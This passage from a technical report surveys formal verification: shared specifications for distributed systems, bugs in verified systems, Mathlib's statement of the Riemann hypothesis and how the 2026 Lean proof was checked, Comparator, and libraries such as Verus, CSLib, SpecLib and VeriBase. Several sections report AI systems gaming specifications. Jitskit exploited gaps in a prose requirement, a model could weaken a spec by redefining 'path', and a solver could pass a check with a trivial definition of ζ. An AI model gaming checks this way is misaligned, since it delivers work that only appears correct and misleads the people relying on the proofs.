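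This specification doesn't mention leaders, votes or messages, so both Raft and Paxos, an older family of protocols, can meet it. Someone could prove a database correct on top of the service and later replace one protocol with the other without redoing that proof. The specification also shows the effect of MongoDB's choice, since losing a committed command in a power failure would shrink L. Developers who want the faster setting would need a weaker service specification, and the programs above it would have to tolerate the loss.

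The two approaches can be combined. A shared service specification could supply the invariants that every implementation should meet. People would review these invariants once, and agents would generate a model of each system's code and check the model against them. Each system would still need its own code-specific invariants.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A service specification can also leave out something its users expect. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an example in IronFleet, a verified implementation of Paxos. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, the reply gets lost, and the client repeats the request. The counter should rise by 1, not 2. IronFleet's code recognized repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. When the researchers changed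 seven lines to disable the feature, the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of *linearizability*, the strongest of the consistency guarantees that databases commonly offer, did not include this property, and they added a comment to make that clear.

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two other verified systems: Verdi, which implements Raft, and Chapar, a data store with a weaker guarantee. They found 16 bugs, including two in specifications and three in verification tools. The other 11 were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part of a system to the network and disk, or in how the system used its surroundings. The table shows four of them.

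| System | Assumption | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from a TCP connection returns a whole request | The read returned part of it, and the server crashed |
| Chapar | The network delivers each message exactly once | UDP repeated an old update, which overwrote a newer one |
| Verdi | Every entry in the log file is complete | A crash cut an entry short, and the server then crashed whenever it restarted |
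| Verdi | If the saved snapshot does not open, there is none | A temporary error made the server ignore saved data |

In more than eight months, the researchers found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 such mistakes. The unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

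Each of the three verified systems had its own shim layer, so each team had to work out separately how networks and files behave. Fonseca and colleagues recommend reusable shim layers. A shared model of the network would help too, but one model will not suit every program. In *Verdi*, Wilcox, Woos and colleagues defined several network models with different kinds of failure, and verified ways to adapt a program from one to another. Someone still has to choose the model that matches the real connection. Chapar's algorithm, for example, was designed for a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP.

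A shared model of files must allow a crash during any operation. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a server crash in between lost the data. With a file model that allows such crashes, a proof that the data survive would have failed at this step. Safely writing the new snapshot before erasing the old one would have fixed the bug.

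Such models also need testing against real operating systems, as Bishop and colleagues tested theirs. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that repeat and reorder packets, cut disk writes short and make system calls fail. The tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. No model of networks or files would have caught one of the three they missed, in which a Verdi server restarted more than 500,000 requests behind and the leader crashed because it ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the server had missed.

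## Shared mathematics: Mathlib and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

Specifications of unrelated programs share much of their mathematics. A specification of Raft needs lists and majorities, and ML-KEM's failure bound needs polynomials and probabilities. Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, is the largest collection of definitions of these concepts. Most of its contributors are interested in mathematics itself, but the proofs about SymCrypt's ML-KEM code also use Mathlib.

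The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much work a shared definition can save. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement it proved takes one line, which experts had written and examined before the proof existed.

### Why a Mathlib theorem can be short

In June 2026, Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors, according to Lean (2026). In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Taylor (2026) gives the library as the main reason for using Lean. Anyone can propose an addition, but other contributors review it and a maintainer has to approve it. Besides a correct proof, reviewers want definitions that later users can build on. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of problems stated in Lean, notes that contributors may have to generalize a specialized result before Mathlib can take it.

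Limits are an example of this generality. Textbooks give separate definitions for the limit of a function as x approaches 3, as x approaches 3 from the left, and as x grows without bound. Mathlib covers all three with one definition, which uses a concept called a filter (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*). A theorem about filters then applies to every kind of limit, though the definition looks strange to anyone who learned the textbook ones.

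Each definition in Mathlib can use all the earlier ones, so a new statement needs to define only the terms specific to it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, doesn't have to define complex numbers, infinite sums or the Riemann zeta function.

### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

The *zeta function* starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. The input can also be a complex number a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is the *real part*. The sum converges only when the real part is greater than 1, but there is exactly one way to extend the function smoothly to all other complex numbers except 1. At 1 it has a *pole*, meaning its values grow without limit as s approaches 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where the extended function is zero, which has consequences for how the primes are distributed.

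In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is that for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- there is no natural number n for which s = −2(n + 1), and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function is zero at all of these values, which are called the *trivial zeros*. Mathematicians already understand them, and the hypothesis is about the other zeros.

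The condition s ≠ 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Lean sets 1/0 to 0. Mathlib's definition of ζ subtracts 1/(1 − s) from another expression. At s = 1 the subtracted term is 0, so ζ(1) equals (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is a constant close to 0.577. Lean users call such a number a *junk value* because it has no mathematical meaning.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that examines the statement clause by clause, describes how the condition s ≠ 1 was added. David Loeffler's first version left it out, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the junk value there had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, making the formal statement false for a reason unrelated to primes.

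The table shows what happens if someone changes one condition.

| Change | Effect on the statement |
|---|---|
| Leave out the trivial zeros condition | False, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| Let n be any complex number | True for no good reason, because every s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n |
| Leave out s ≠ 1 | None, because Mathlib's value at 1 is not 0 |

Nobody could prove the false version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. The version with a complex n is more dangerous because it has a proof a few lines long that Lean would accept.

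### Testing a definition with theorems

Even a careful reader of that line has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, which is much harder to read than the sum. People can test the definition by proving familiar facts about ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work 16 months before the proof of the hypothesis.

One fact is that ζ(2) = π²/6. On its own this rules out little, since a function that always returned π²/6 would pass. The *Euler product* is a stronger test. It states that when the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the product of

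1/(1 − 1/pˢ)

over all primes p. With s = 2, the first four primes give 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48, or about 1.595, and further primes bring the product closer to 1.645.

Neither fact tests the part of the function that the hypothesis is about. Suppose someone had defined ζ(s) as the infinite sum for every s. In Lean, a sum that does not converge has the junk value 0, so ζ(0.3) would be 0 and the formal Riemann hypothesis would be false. The definition would still give the right value at 2 and satisfy the Euler product, because the sum converges in both cases.

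The *functional equation* catches this mistake, because it relates values on the two sides of the line where the real part is 1/2:

ζ(1 − s) = 2(2π)⁻ˢ Γ(s) cos(πs/2) ζ(s).

The function Γ extends factorials to other numbers, and Γ(2) = 1. Putting s = 2 into the equation gives

ζ(−1) = 2 × 1/(4π²) × 1 × (−1) × π²/6 = −1/12,

whereas the wrong definition gives ζ(−1) = 0. With s = 3, the cosine is 0, so ζ(−2) = 0, which is the first trivial zero.

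Mathlib also proves that ζ equals the sum whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that ζ has a derivative everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. So if Mathlib defines sums and derivatives correctly, its ζ is correct everywhere except at 1, where the zeta function is undefined.

Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. The theorem's statement does not mention ζ, but its proof uses *L-functions*, which are relatives of ζ. The definitions therefore have the two-sided use that DeepSpec asked for.

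### What the proof left for people to read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the release contained 175,187 Lean files but no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem they checked was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the files. Someone also wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof,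 which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

Andrew Sutherland at MIT, one of the people who compiled the proof, found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. This check matters because a doctored copy of Mathlib could have given ζ a different meaning without changing the text of the theorem.

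The community used several checkers because AI models had become good at finding bugs in them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche run incorrectly, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and used Aeneas, the tool behind the SymCrypt proofs, to verify the translation. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

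On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. People still had to read the same amount, about 24 lines, consisting of the file of statements that both versions contain, the names of the theorems and the list of axioms. They did not need to understand the proof. For those who want to, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft guide, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

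Not all of those lines come from Mathlib. The release also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and it supplies its own three statements of that result, which have had less scrutiny. One of these functions leaves out the even numbers:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

The factor 1 − 1/2ˢ is zero at s = 0, at about 9.06i, at about 18.13i and so on, all with real part 0. One of the release's statements covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If it had used ≤ instead of < at the lower end, these zeros would have made it false. Artificial Wasteland used Lean to check what such clauses exclude.

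### What Comparator checks

Lean's *Comparator* was one of the two tools that compared the statements. To use it, someone who wants a proof writes a challenge file that states the theorem with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. The person who claims to have a proof supplies a solution file with the same theorem.

Comparator checks that every definition the theorem statement depends on, directly or indirectly, is the same in both files. Comparing only the text of the two theorems would miss a solution file that defines its own ζ as a function that always returns 1. That function has no zeros, so the Riemann hypothesis holds for it trivially, and the theorem looks exactly like the real one. Comparator then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the whole solution through Lean's proof checker. It compiles the files in a sandbox because compiling Lean code can run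 other programs.

Users of Comparator have to trust the challenge file and everything it imports. A solver can also easily exploit challenges that require an answer as well as a proof. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenger expects "true" or "false", but a solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself, so a person has to check the answer.

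Comparator also cannot establish that a Lean theorem matches the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from section 5.

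### Conjectures stated wrongly

Few statements have had as much attention as Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. Formal Conjectures, a project started at Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Like Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, these statements exist before anyone has a proof, so provers cannot adjust them to suit their results. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, its Lean theorem used the project's existing statement with only superficial changes.

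The project has corrected 291 wrong statements. The table groups them by cause, with one example of each.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread Lean notation | 9 | A misplaced bracket asked whether single ratios are infinite, not whether the ratios grow without limit |
| Misunderstood how Lean represents something | 103 | "Every coefficient is odd" was false for every polynomial |
| Mistranslated the text | 140 | A condition in the text was missing |
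| Unwritten convention in the text | 23 | A question meant for large numbers covered small ones too |
| Error in the text | 16 | A condition had lost the words "at most" |

The mistake about odd coefficients is easy to make. On paper, 3 + 5X has two coefficients, and both are odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of X, and those of X², X³ and so on are 0, which is even. The corrected definition checks only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

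In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the original text was clear and correct, and the person or AI that translated it introduced the error. The corrections don't measure how many errors remain, but an audit of 100 statements from the collection found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Of those 14, seven were still reasonable problems, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. None of the 100 was an open problem, and about a third were simple tests, so the error rate for open conjectures may be different.

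The project looks for such errors by regularly having AI systems try to prove and disprove its statements. When one succeeds, it has usually found a mistake in the statement rather than solved the problem. More than a third of the collection consists of tests and basic facts about its definitions, a smaller version of what Loeffler and Stoll did for ζ.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of problems used to measure how well AI proves theorems, and got 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. Many of the warnings may be false alarms, but for 398 of them the checks produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample. Because the versions overlap, these numbers do not give an error rate. Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers.

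Short statements can be wrong too. In a list of problems from a workshop, AIM gives the Riemann hypothesis as a single reference to Mathlib's definition, which leaves little room for error. Another problem on the list is to find a constant, called C in the comment above it. The Lean version requires a C greater than C, so it cannot be proved. *OEIS Open* (2026), a set of unsolved problems for AI, reduces the risk of such errors by using only conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

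### When the library lacks a definition

A conjecture can be stated in one line only if Mathlib already defines the terms it uses. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Anyone who wants to rely on that statement has to review those lines first.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom has a similar problem. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 unusual ones called sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not define. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considered the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. But as with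 the Sail processor model, a proof is unlikely to reveal a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that lets extra groups onto the list.

Adding the missing definitions to Mathlib takes time. Before a project like Formal Conjectures can use a new definition from Mathlib, the definition has to pass review and appear in a monthly release, and the project has to upgrade to that release. Formal Conjectures therefore keeps 251 files of its own definitions and supporting results, and gradually moves them into Mathlib. Until a definition is moved, other projects may define the same thing differently.

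AI can write definitions much faster than Mathlib's reviewers can check them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against formalizing everything as quickly as possible, because a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it. Their example is an AI-written formalization of a sphere-packing result. A team of mathematicians already working on the same result found it easier to discard the AI's code and write their own, again with AI's help, than to clean it up.

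### When the library changes

Mathlib changes every day, so its users have to keep updating their work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that a collection of problems can stop compiling within months. A change to a definition can also alter a problem's meaning without stopping it from compiling.

A new definition can cause trouble even if it is mathematically equivalent to the old one. ProofNet, a collection that uses Mathlib, originally wrote out the conditions for a "perfect set" because Mathlib had no definition of one. A later version uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians can switch freely between the two definitions on paper, but in Lean, as with the separate RISC-V models, someone first has to prove that they agree.

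Formal Conjectures handles this by releasing frozen sets of problems, each tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib. This lets people compare AI systems on the same statements, but mistakes in a frozen set remain until the next set is released.

The two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis also use different versions of Mathlib. The line that states the hypothesis is the same in both, but some of the definitions it depends on differ. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as writing that "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent". The page's own 32 theorems about the statements compile with both versions, which suggests, but does not prove, that the changes did not affect the meaning.

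## Libraries of program components: Verus, CSLib, SpecLib and VeriBase

Mathlib defines numbers, limits and polynomials, but most programs also use components such as hash tables, lists and sorting routines. Several libraries supply these components with formal specifications, so people verifying a program don't have to define them first. Other libraries supply reusable proofs.

### A hash table seen as a map

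Verus is a tool for verifying Rust programs. Programmers write conditions beside the code, and a solver checks that the code meets them. Verus's standard library describes a data structure by its *view*, the mathematical object it represents. In the release *vstd 0.0.0-2025-11-05-1950* (2025), for example, the view of a growable array is a sequence.

A hash table stores values under keys, such as ages under names. A hash function turns each key into a number that determines where in memory the value goes. When the table fills up, it moves its contents to a larger block of memory. Programs that use the table rarely depend on these details, so its view is just a *map*, which gives each key one value, as in {Ann ↦ 31, Bob ↦ 45}.

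The Verus documentation page *HashMapWithView* specifies the operations by what they do to this map. The table shows four of them, where M is the map before the operation.

| Operation | Result | Map afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| insert(k, v) | – | M with v stored under k |
| get(k) | The value under k, or "none" | M |
| remove(k) | The value under k, or "none" | M without k |
| reserve(n) | – | M |

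The last operation sets aside memory for n more entries. It may move the whole table, but the map stays the same.

Suppose a program inserts 31 under the key Ann, then 32 under the same key, and then looks up Ann. The map is {Ann ↦ 31} after the first step and {Ann ↦ 32} after the second, so the lookup returns 32. This argument uses only facts about maps, so it would still hold if Rust's developers redesigned the hash table. The specification also requires insert to add the entry, which avoids the gap that Swamy and Lahiri found in an AI-written hash table, whose insert operation could always refuse to add one.

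However, nobody has proved that Rust's hash table meets this specification. The documentation calls the Verus version a "trusted wrapper" around Rust's own table, and the source file, Verus' *hash.rs*, states the table's behaviour as axioms. They apply only if the keys meet three conditions:

- The hash function always gives the same number for the same key. Otherwise a lookup could search the wrong place.
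- Rust's equality test treats two keys as equal exactly when they are identical.
- Copying a key produces an identical key.

The second condition matters if, for example, a programmer defines a type of name that ignores capitalization. The real table then treats "Ann" and "ANN" as one key, while the map treats them as two. If the program stores 31 under "Ann" and then 32 under "ANN", a proof could conclude that the value under "Ann" is still 31, although the table would return 32.

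The library assumes the three conditions for Rust's basic types, such as whole numbers. Programmers who use their own type as a key have to add the assumption themselves, because Verus cannot yet prove it. That takes one line, so the adaptation cost a is tiny, but every such line adds to the trusted base.

Other verification tools have similar libraries. Zhang and colleagues mention Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, whose standard libraries contain already verified components. They also describe VSTlib, which specifies parts of the C environment such as memory allocation and locks. Its developers verified some of these parts and assumed that other parts meet their specifications.

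### CSLib's two parts

Lean has had no library of this kind on the scale of Mathlib. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose one for computer science, with one part for theory and another for verifying everyday code. The group includes researchers at Amazon, Google DeepMind and several universities.

The first part is a collection of definitions and theorems about algorithms, data structures, logics and models of computation. One example is merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. One theorem states that it sorts correctly, and a second limits the work: sorting n items takes at most

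n × ⌈log₂ n⌉

comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For eight items, the limit is 8 × 3 = 24.

To state the second theorem, Barrett and colleagues make each function return a count along with its result. The programmer marks the steps that add to the count, here the comparisons. If the programmer forgets a mark, Lean can still accept a proof of a limit that is too low. The method also cannot prove that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps.

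*Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) describes the definitions that much of the first part builds on. The central one is a *labelled transition system*, a set of states with labelled steps between them. A coffee machine might go from "waiting" to "paid" on the step "coin", and back again on the step "coffee". The library defines once which states such a system can reach and when two systems behave alike, and both definitions work for many models of computation. Simple machines called automata are a special case. CSLib proves in one line the standard theorem that an automaton with several possible next steps can be replaced by one that has a single next step and accepts the same inputs.

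Some definitions in Mathlib are convenient for proofs but useless in a running program. For example, Mathlib defines a set as a condition that its members satisfy, and a program cannot list the members from that condition alone. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes this problem for an algorithm that learns automata. Its proofs reuse Mathlib's theorems, but the program needed separate data structures that it could compute with.

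CSLib favours definitions that can run. Mathlib, for example, defines an infinite type only as one that is not finite. CSLib adds a definition that includes a function for taking any finite set of the type's values and returning a value outside it. A compiler could use such a function to choose a variable name that a program has not used.

The second part of CSLib centres on Boole, a simple language designed to sit between ordinary code and Lean. The plan is to translate languages such as Rust, Python and C++ into Boole, then generate Lean statements that together imply the code is correct. Barrett and colleagues show how this works for a loop that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. Shortened, it looks like this:

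```
sum := 0; i := 0;
while (i < n)
  invariant (i <= n && (i * (i-1)) div 2 == sum)
{ sum := sum + i; i := i + 1; }
```

The invariant must hold before every pass through the loop. At the start, i and sum are both 0, so it holds. A pass adds i to the sum and 1 to i, and the invariant still holds because

i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2.

The loop stops when i = n, so the final sum is n(n − 1)/2. A prototype tool generated four Lean statements for this program, and an automatic solver proved them all.

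The table gives the state of the library in February 2026 and the group's targets, which it called tentative.

| | Theory | Everyday code |
|---|---|---|
| Existed in February 2026 | Transition systems, program equivalences, some automata, a linear logic, a few sorting and searching algorithms | First version of Boole |
| Target for the end of 2026 | Many of the algorithms and most of the models in typical undergraduate courses | Boole versions of many elementary algorithms, with proofs |
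| Target for the end of 2027 | Complexity theory, concurrency, randomized and quantum algorithms | Verification of at least one substantial real system |

In a May talk about CSLib, Barrett (2026) still listed larger programs, realistic programming languages and a library of verified programs as next steps. In June, *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for economics and computation, reported that its developers were waiting for complexity theory libraries to mature before finishing their formalizations of several papers. In November, Zhang and colleagues described CSLib as still at an early stage. Someone verifying a Rust program today is therefore more likely to find the necessary specifications in a tool such as Verus.

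### A database specification from reviewed parts

Verus's library specifies a hash table used inside one program. Correct behavior is harder to specify for a database, because it has to serve many clients at once. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes SpecLib, a library from which an AI agent would assemble specifications for databases and similar systems.

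The proposal grew out of failed experiments with AI systems that repeatedly write, measure and improve code. Zheng and colleagues gave one such system, Jitskit, a budget of $50 and a prose description of a *key-value store*, a simple database that works like a shared hash table. The store it produced was fast but lost updates. The researchers wanted strong consistency, but their description left gaps in what it required across several operations, and the AI exploited them. In another experiment, the AI produced a fast design with a concurrency bug that the tests missed and the researchers found by reading the code.

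With SpecLib, the designer would list the desired operations and a consistency guarantee in a short file. Instead of writing its own specification, an agent would then combine the matching parts of the library, which people had already reviewed. The library would contain mathematical states, rules for single operations, and guarantees about operations that overlap.

Take a store with two operations, get and put. Its state is a map M, and the rules for single operations are nearly the same as for the hash table:

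- put(k, v) stores v under k in M and returns "ok".
- get(k) returns the value under k, or "none", and leaves M unchanged.

These rules do not settle what a get may return while another client's put is still in progress. The designer settles that by choosing a consistency guarantee, such as *linearizability*. Call the record of when each operation started, when it ended and what it returned a *history*. A history is linearizable if all its completed operations can go in a single order such that

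1. an operation that ended before another started comes before it, and
2. every result is what the rules give when the operations run one at a time in that order.

The order may include or omit an operation that started but never returned. A store is linearizable if it produces only linearizable histories.

In the following example, the value under x is 0 at the start.

| Client | Operation | Starts | Ends | Result |
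|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | put(x, 1) | 1 | 6 | ok |
| Bob | get(x) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | get(x) | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Bob got 1, so Ann's put must come before his get. Bob's get ended before Carol's started, so his comes before hers. The only possible order is Ann, Bob, Carol, and in that order Carol should have got 1, so the history is not linearizable. If Bob had got 0 as well, the history would have been linearizable in the order Bob, Carol, Ann, since Ann's put was still running.

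This guarantee rules out a store that drops data. Suppose two clients store values under a and b at the same time, both receive "ok", and a later get(a) returns "none". Both puts ended before the get started, so they come before it in any allowed order, and neither put nor get can remove a. No allowed order gives this result, so nobody could prove that the store meets the specification.

Linearizability does not prevent every lost update. Suppose a counter stands at 5 and two clients each want to add 1. Both get 5, and both put 6. The counter should be 7, but the history is still linearizable because every result is consistent with the order get, get, put, put. To prevent this, the designer needs an operation that reads and writes in one step, or a *transaction*, which makes several operations behave like one. The designer also has to decide whether a request that a client sends twice counts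 as one operation or two, which IronFleet's specification left open.

Some parts cannot be combined. Suppose two servers hold copies of the data and the connection between them fails. A client puts 1 under x on one server, and another client then requests x from the second server. The second server has not received the put, so it must either leave the request unanswered or risk returning an old value. The *CAP theorem* is the general result that a store cannot both stay linearizable and answer every request when its servers may lose contact. Zheng and colleagues want the agent to detect and explain such conflicts, but how to do this is an open problem.

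SpecLib is a design that nobody has evaluated. The $50 experiment shows how a prose requirement can fail, but it doesn't show that an agent with a SpecLib specification would build a correct store. The proposal also doesn't specify how many parts real databases would need or who would review them.

### Sharing a specification without sharing the proofs

Sharing a specification saves people from stating and reviewing the same goal again, and sharing a proof also saves them the work of showing that code meets the goal. In the hash table example, the rule for insert is part of the specification. It implies the lemma that inserting Ann and then Bob gives the same map as inserting Bob and then Ann, which many proofs could use.

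People have to review the rule but not the lemma, which the proof assistant checks. An AI can therefore add lemmas to a library without human review, as long as the proofs contain no unproved assumptions. People still have to review any new definition that appears in the statement of a final theorem.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, built this distinction into their tools. They used Claude to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly about graphs, with shared libraries of definitions and lemmas. Once a person had approved an algorithm's specification, a tool locked it and every library definition it depended on. Otherwise Claude could have weakened the specification by, for example, redefining "path" to include jumps between unconnected points.

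Implementations that share a specification still need separate proofs. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, set out to verify eleven Rust versions of a *doubly linked list*, in which each item links to the next and previous items. All eleven have the same eight operations and semi-formal description, but some store the items in separate pieces of memory, some in an array, and some in a map.

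The description was not precise enough for a proof. It defined the item after X as the one whose previous item is X, and the item before Y as the one whose next item is Y. Suppose a list contains A, B, C and D, with A first and D last. If A links to D, while B and C link only to each other, both definitions hold, but a program that starts at A cannot reach B or C. The proofs therefore also needed conditions on which items a program can reach from either end.

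Antoneac and colleagues wrote a set of instructions for AI agents and reported six runs on three of the eleven versions. The table gives the total number of unproved statements of all kinds in each result.

| List | Model | Unproved statements | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array, run 1 | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 612 |
| Array, run 2 | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Array, run 3 | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 1,539 |
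| Array, run 4 | Claude 4.6 | 19 | 1,122 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 | 8 | 762 |

Two runs on the array version left nothing unproved, but their specifications differed in strength. Run 3 specified the exact order of the items after each operation. Run 2 mostly specified which items were in the list and which came first and last, so code that inserted an item at the wrong place in the middle might still have passed. The agents had started from one shared description, but each wrote its own formal version. A reviewed specification in Verus, like the one for the hash table, would have avoided this difference.

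The other two lists rely on code from outside the project, which the agents described with axioms. A proof that assumes these axioms cannot reveal a bug in that code. The same is true of Verus's hash table.

Some of the proofs can carry over between versions, such as facts about following a chain of links. The rest depend on how the list stores its items. The proof has to track which slots are free if the list uses an array, or show that no two pieces of memory overlap if it uses separate pieces. Antoneac and colleagues expect to build these storage-dependent proofs three times, once for each kind of storage, and then adapt them to each list.

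### Extracting lemmas from finished proofs

Zheng and colleagues found in early experiments that proving code correct used far more of the AI's budget than writing it. They suggest a shared library of proofs for databases, modelled on Mathlib. People usually build such libraries by hand, but Zhang and colleagues have automated the process for simpler programs with VeriBase.

VeriBase starts with programming tasks, each with a formal specification in Lean, and works in three phases. In the first, an AI agent writes a program for each task and proves it correct. One task is to sort numbers by their last digit, which turns 31, 12, 40 into 40, 31, 12.

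In the second phase, the agent makes the solution more general. It replaces "last digit" with any function that gives each item a sorting key, so the same code could sort customers by surname. It then adapts the lemmas. One stated that inserting a number by its last digit adds that number to the list and changes nothing else. The new version covers any type of item and any key.

In the third phase, the agent merges the results from different tasks. Suppose the library already has a function that lists the numbers from any start to any end, and a new task supplies one that always starts at 0. The agent keeps the existing function and adapts the new lemmas to it. Lean rechecks the library after such changes.

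Zhang and colleagues began with 4,191 tasks, of which the agent solved 3,835. The final library has 1,609 code declarations and 3,239 theorems, more than half of them about lists. Building it cost about $431.

The researchers then gave three AI models new tasks from three other collections, with 30 minutes per task. The average success rate was 63.0% without the library and 73.0% with it, and every model improved on every collection. Adding a second library, built from other tasks in the same collection, raised the average to 78.5%.

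Merging and generalizing mattered more than the amount of material. The next table shows one model's results on one collection with different versions of the two libraries combined.

| What the model could search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| The original solutions | 72% |
| General versions, not merged | 65% |
| The full libraries | 85% |

The unmerged version had nearly three times as many declarations as the full libraries, but the model did worse with it than with no library.

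Zhang and colleagues also compared VeriBase with lemmas written by people. They took proof tasks from existing Lean projects and removed most of the supporting theorems that the developers had written. The average success rate was then 56.3%, and it rose to 77.0% with 811 theorems that VeriBase had extracted from other tasks in the same collection. One model, GLM 5.2, solved 62% with no supporting theorems, 81% with VeriBase's and 84% with the original ones. VeriBase's theorems came from the same group of projects as the test tasks, so a library from elsewhere might help less.

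Each of these tasks came with a specification that the models were not allowed to change. VeriBase also leaves the task specifications out of its library. The higher success rates therefore show that the library makes programs easier to write and prove, but they don't show that it makes them easier to specify. In the cost model, S, V, a and b stay the same. Someone could use VeriBase's definitions, such as its definition of a palindrome, in new specifications, but people would have to review those definitions first.

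### Building lemmas across a whole repository

Most of VeriBase's test tasks fit in one file, but real software has many files that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 such projects, translated into Lean from Python and three verification languages. The agents received all 2,705 specifications. One specification, for a simple bank, requires every new account to have a balance of zero. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

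The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the ones it missed tended to depend on the same few invariants, which it had not found. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents try to prove each specification separately when they should be building lemmas that many proofs can share.

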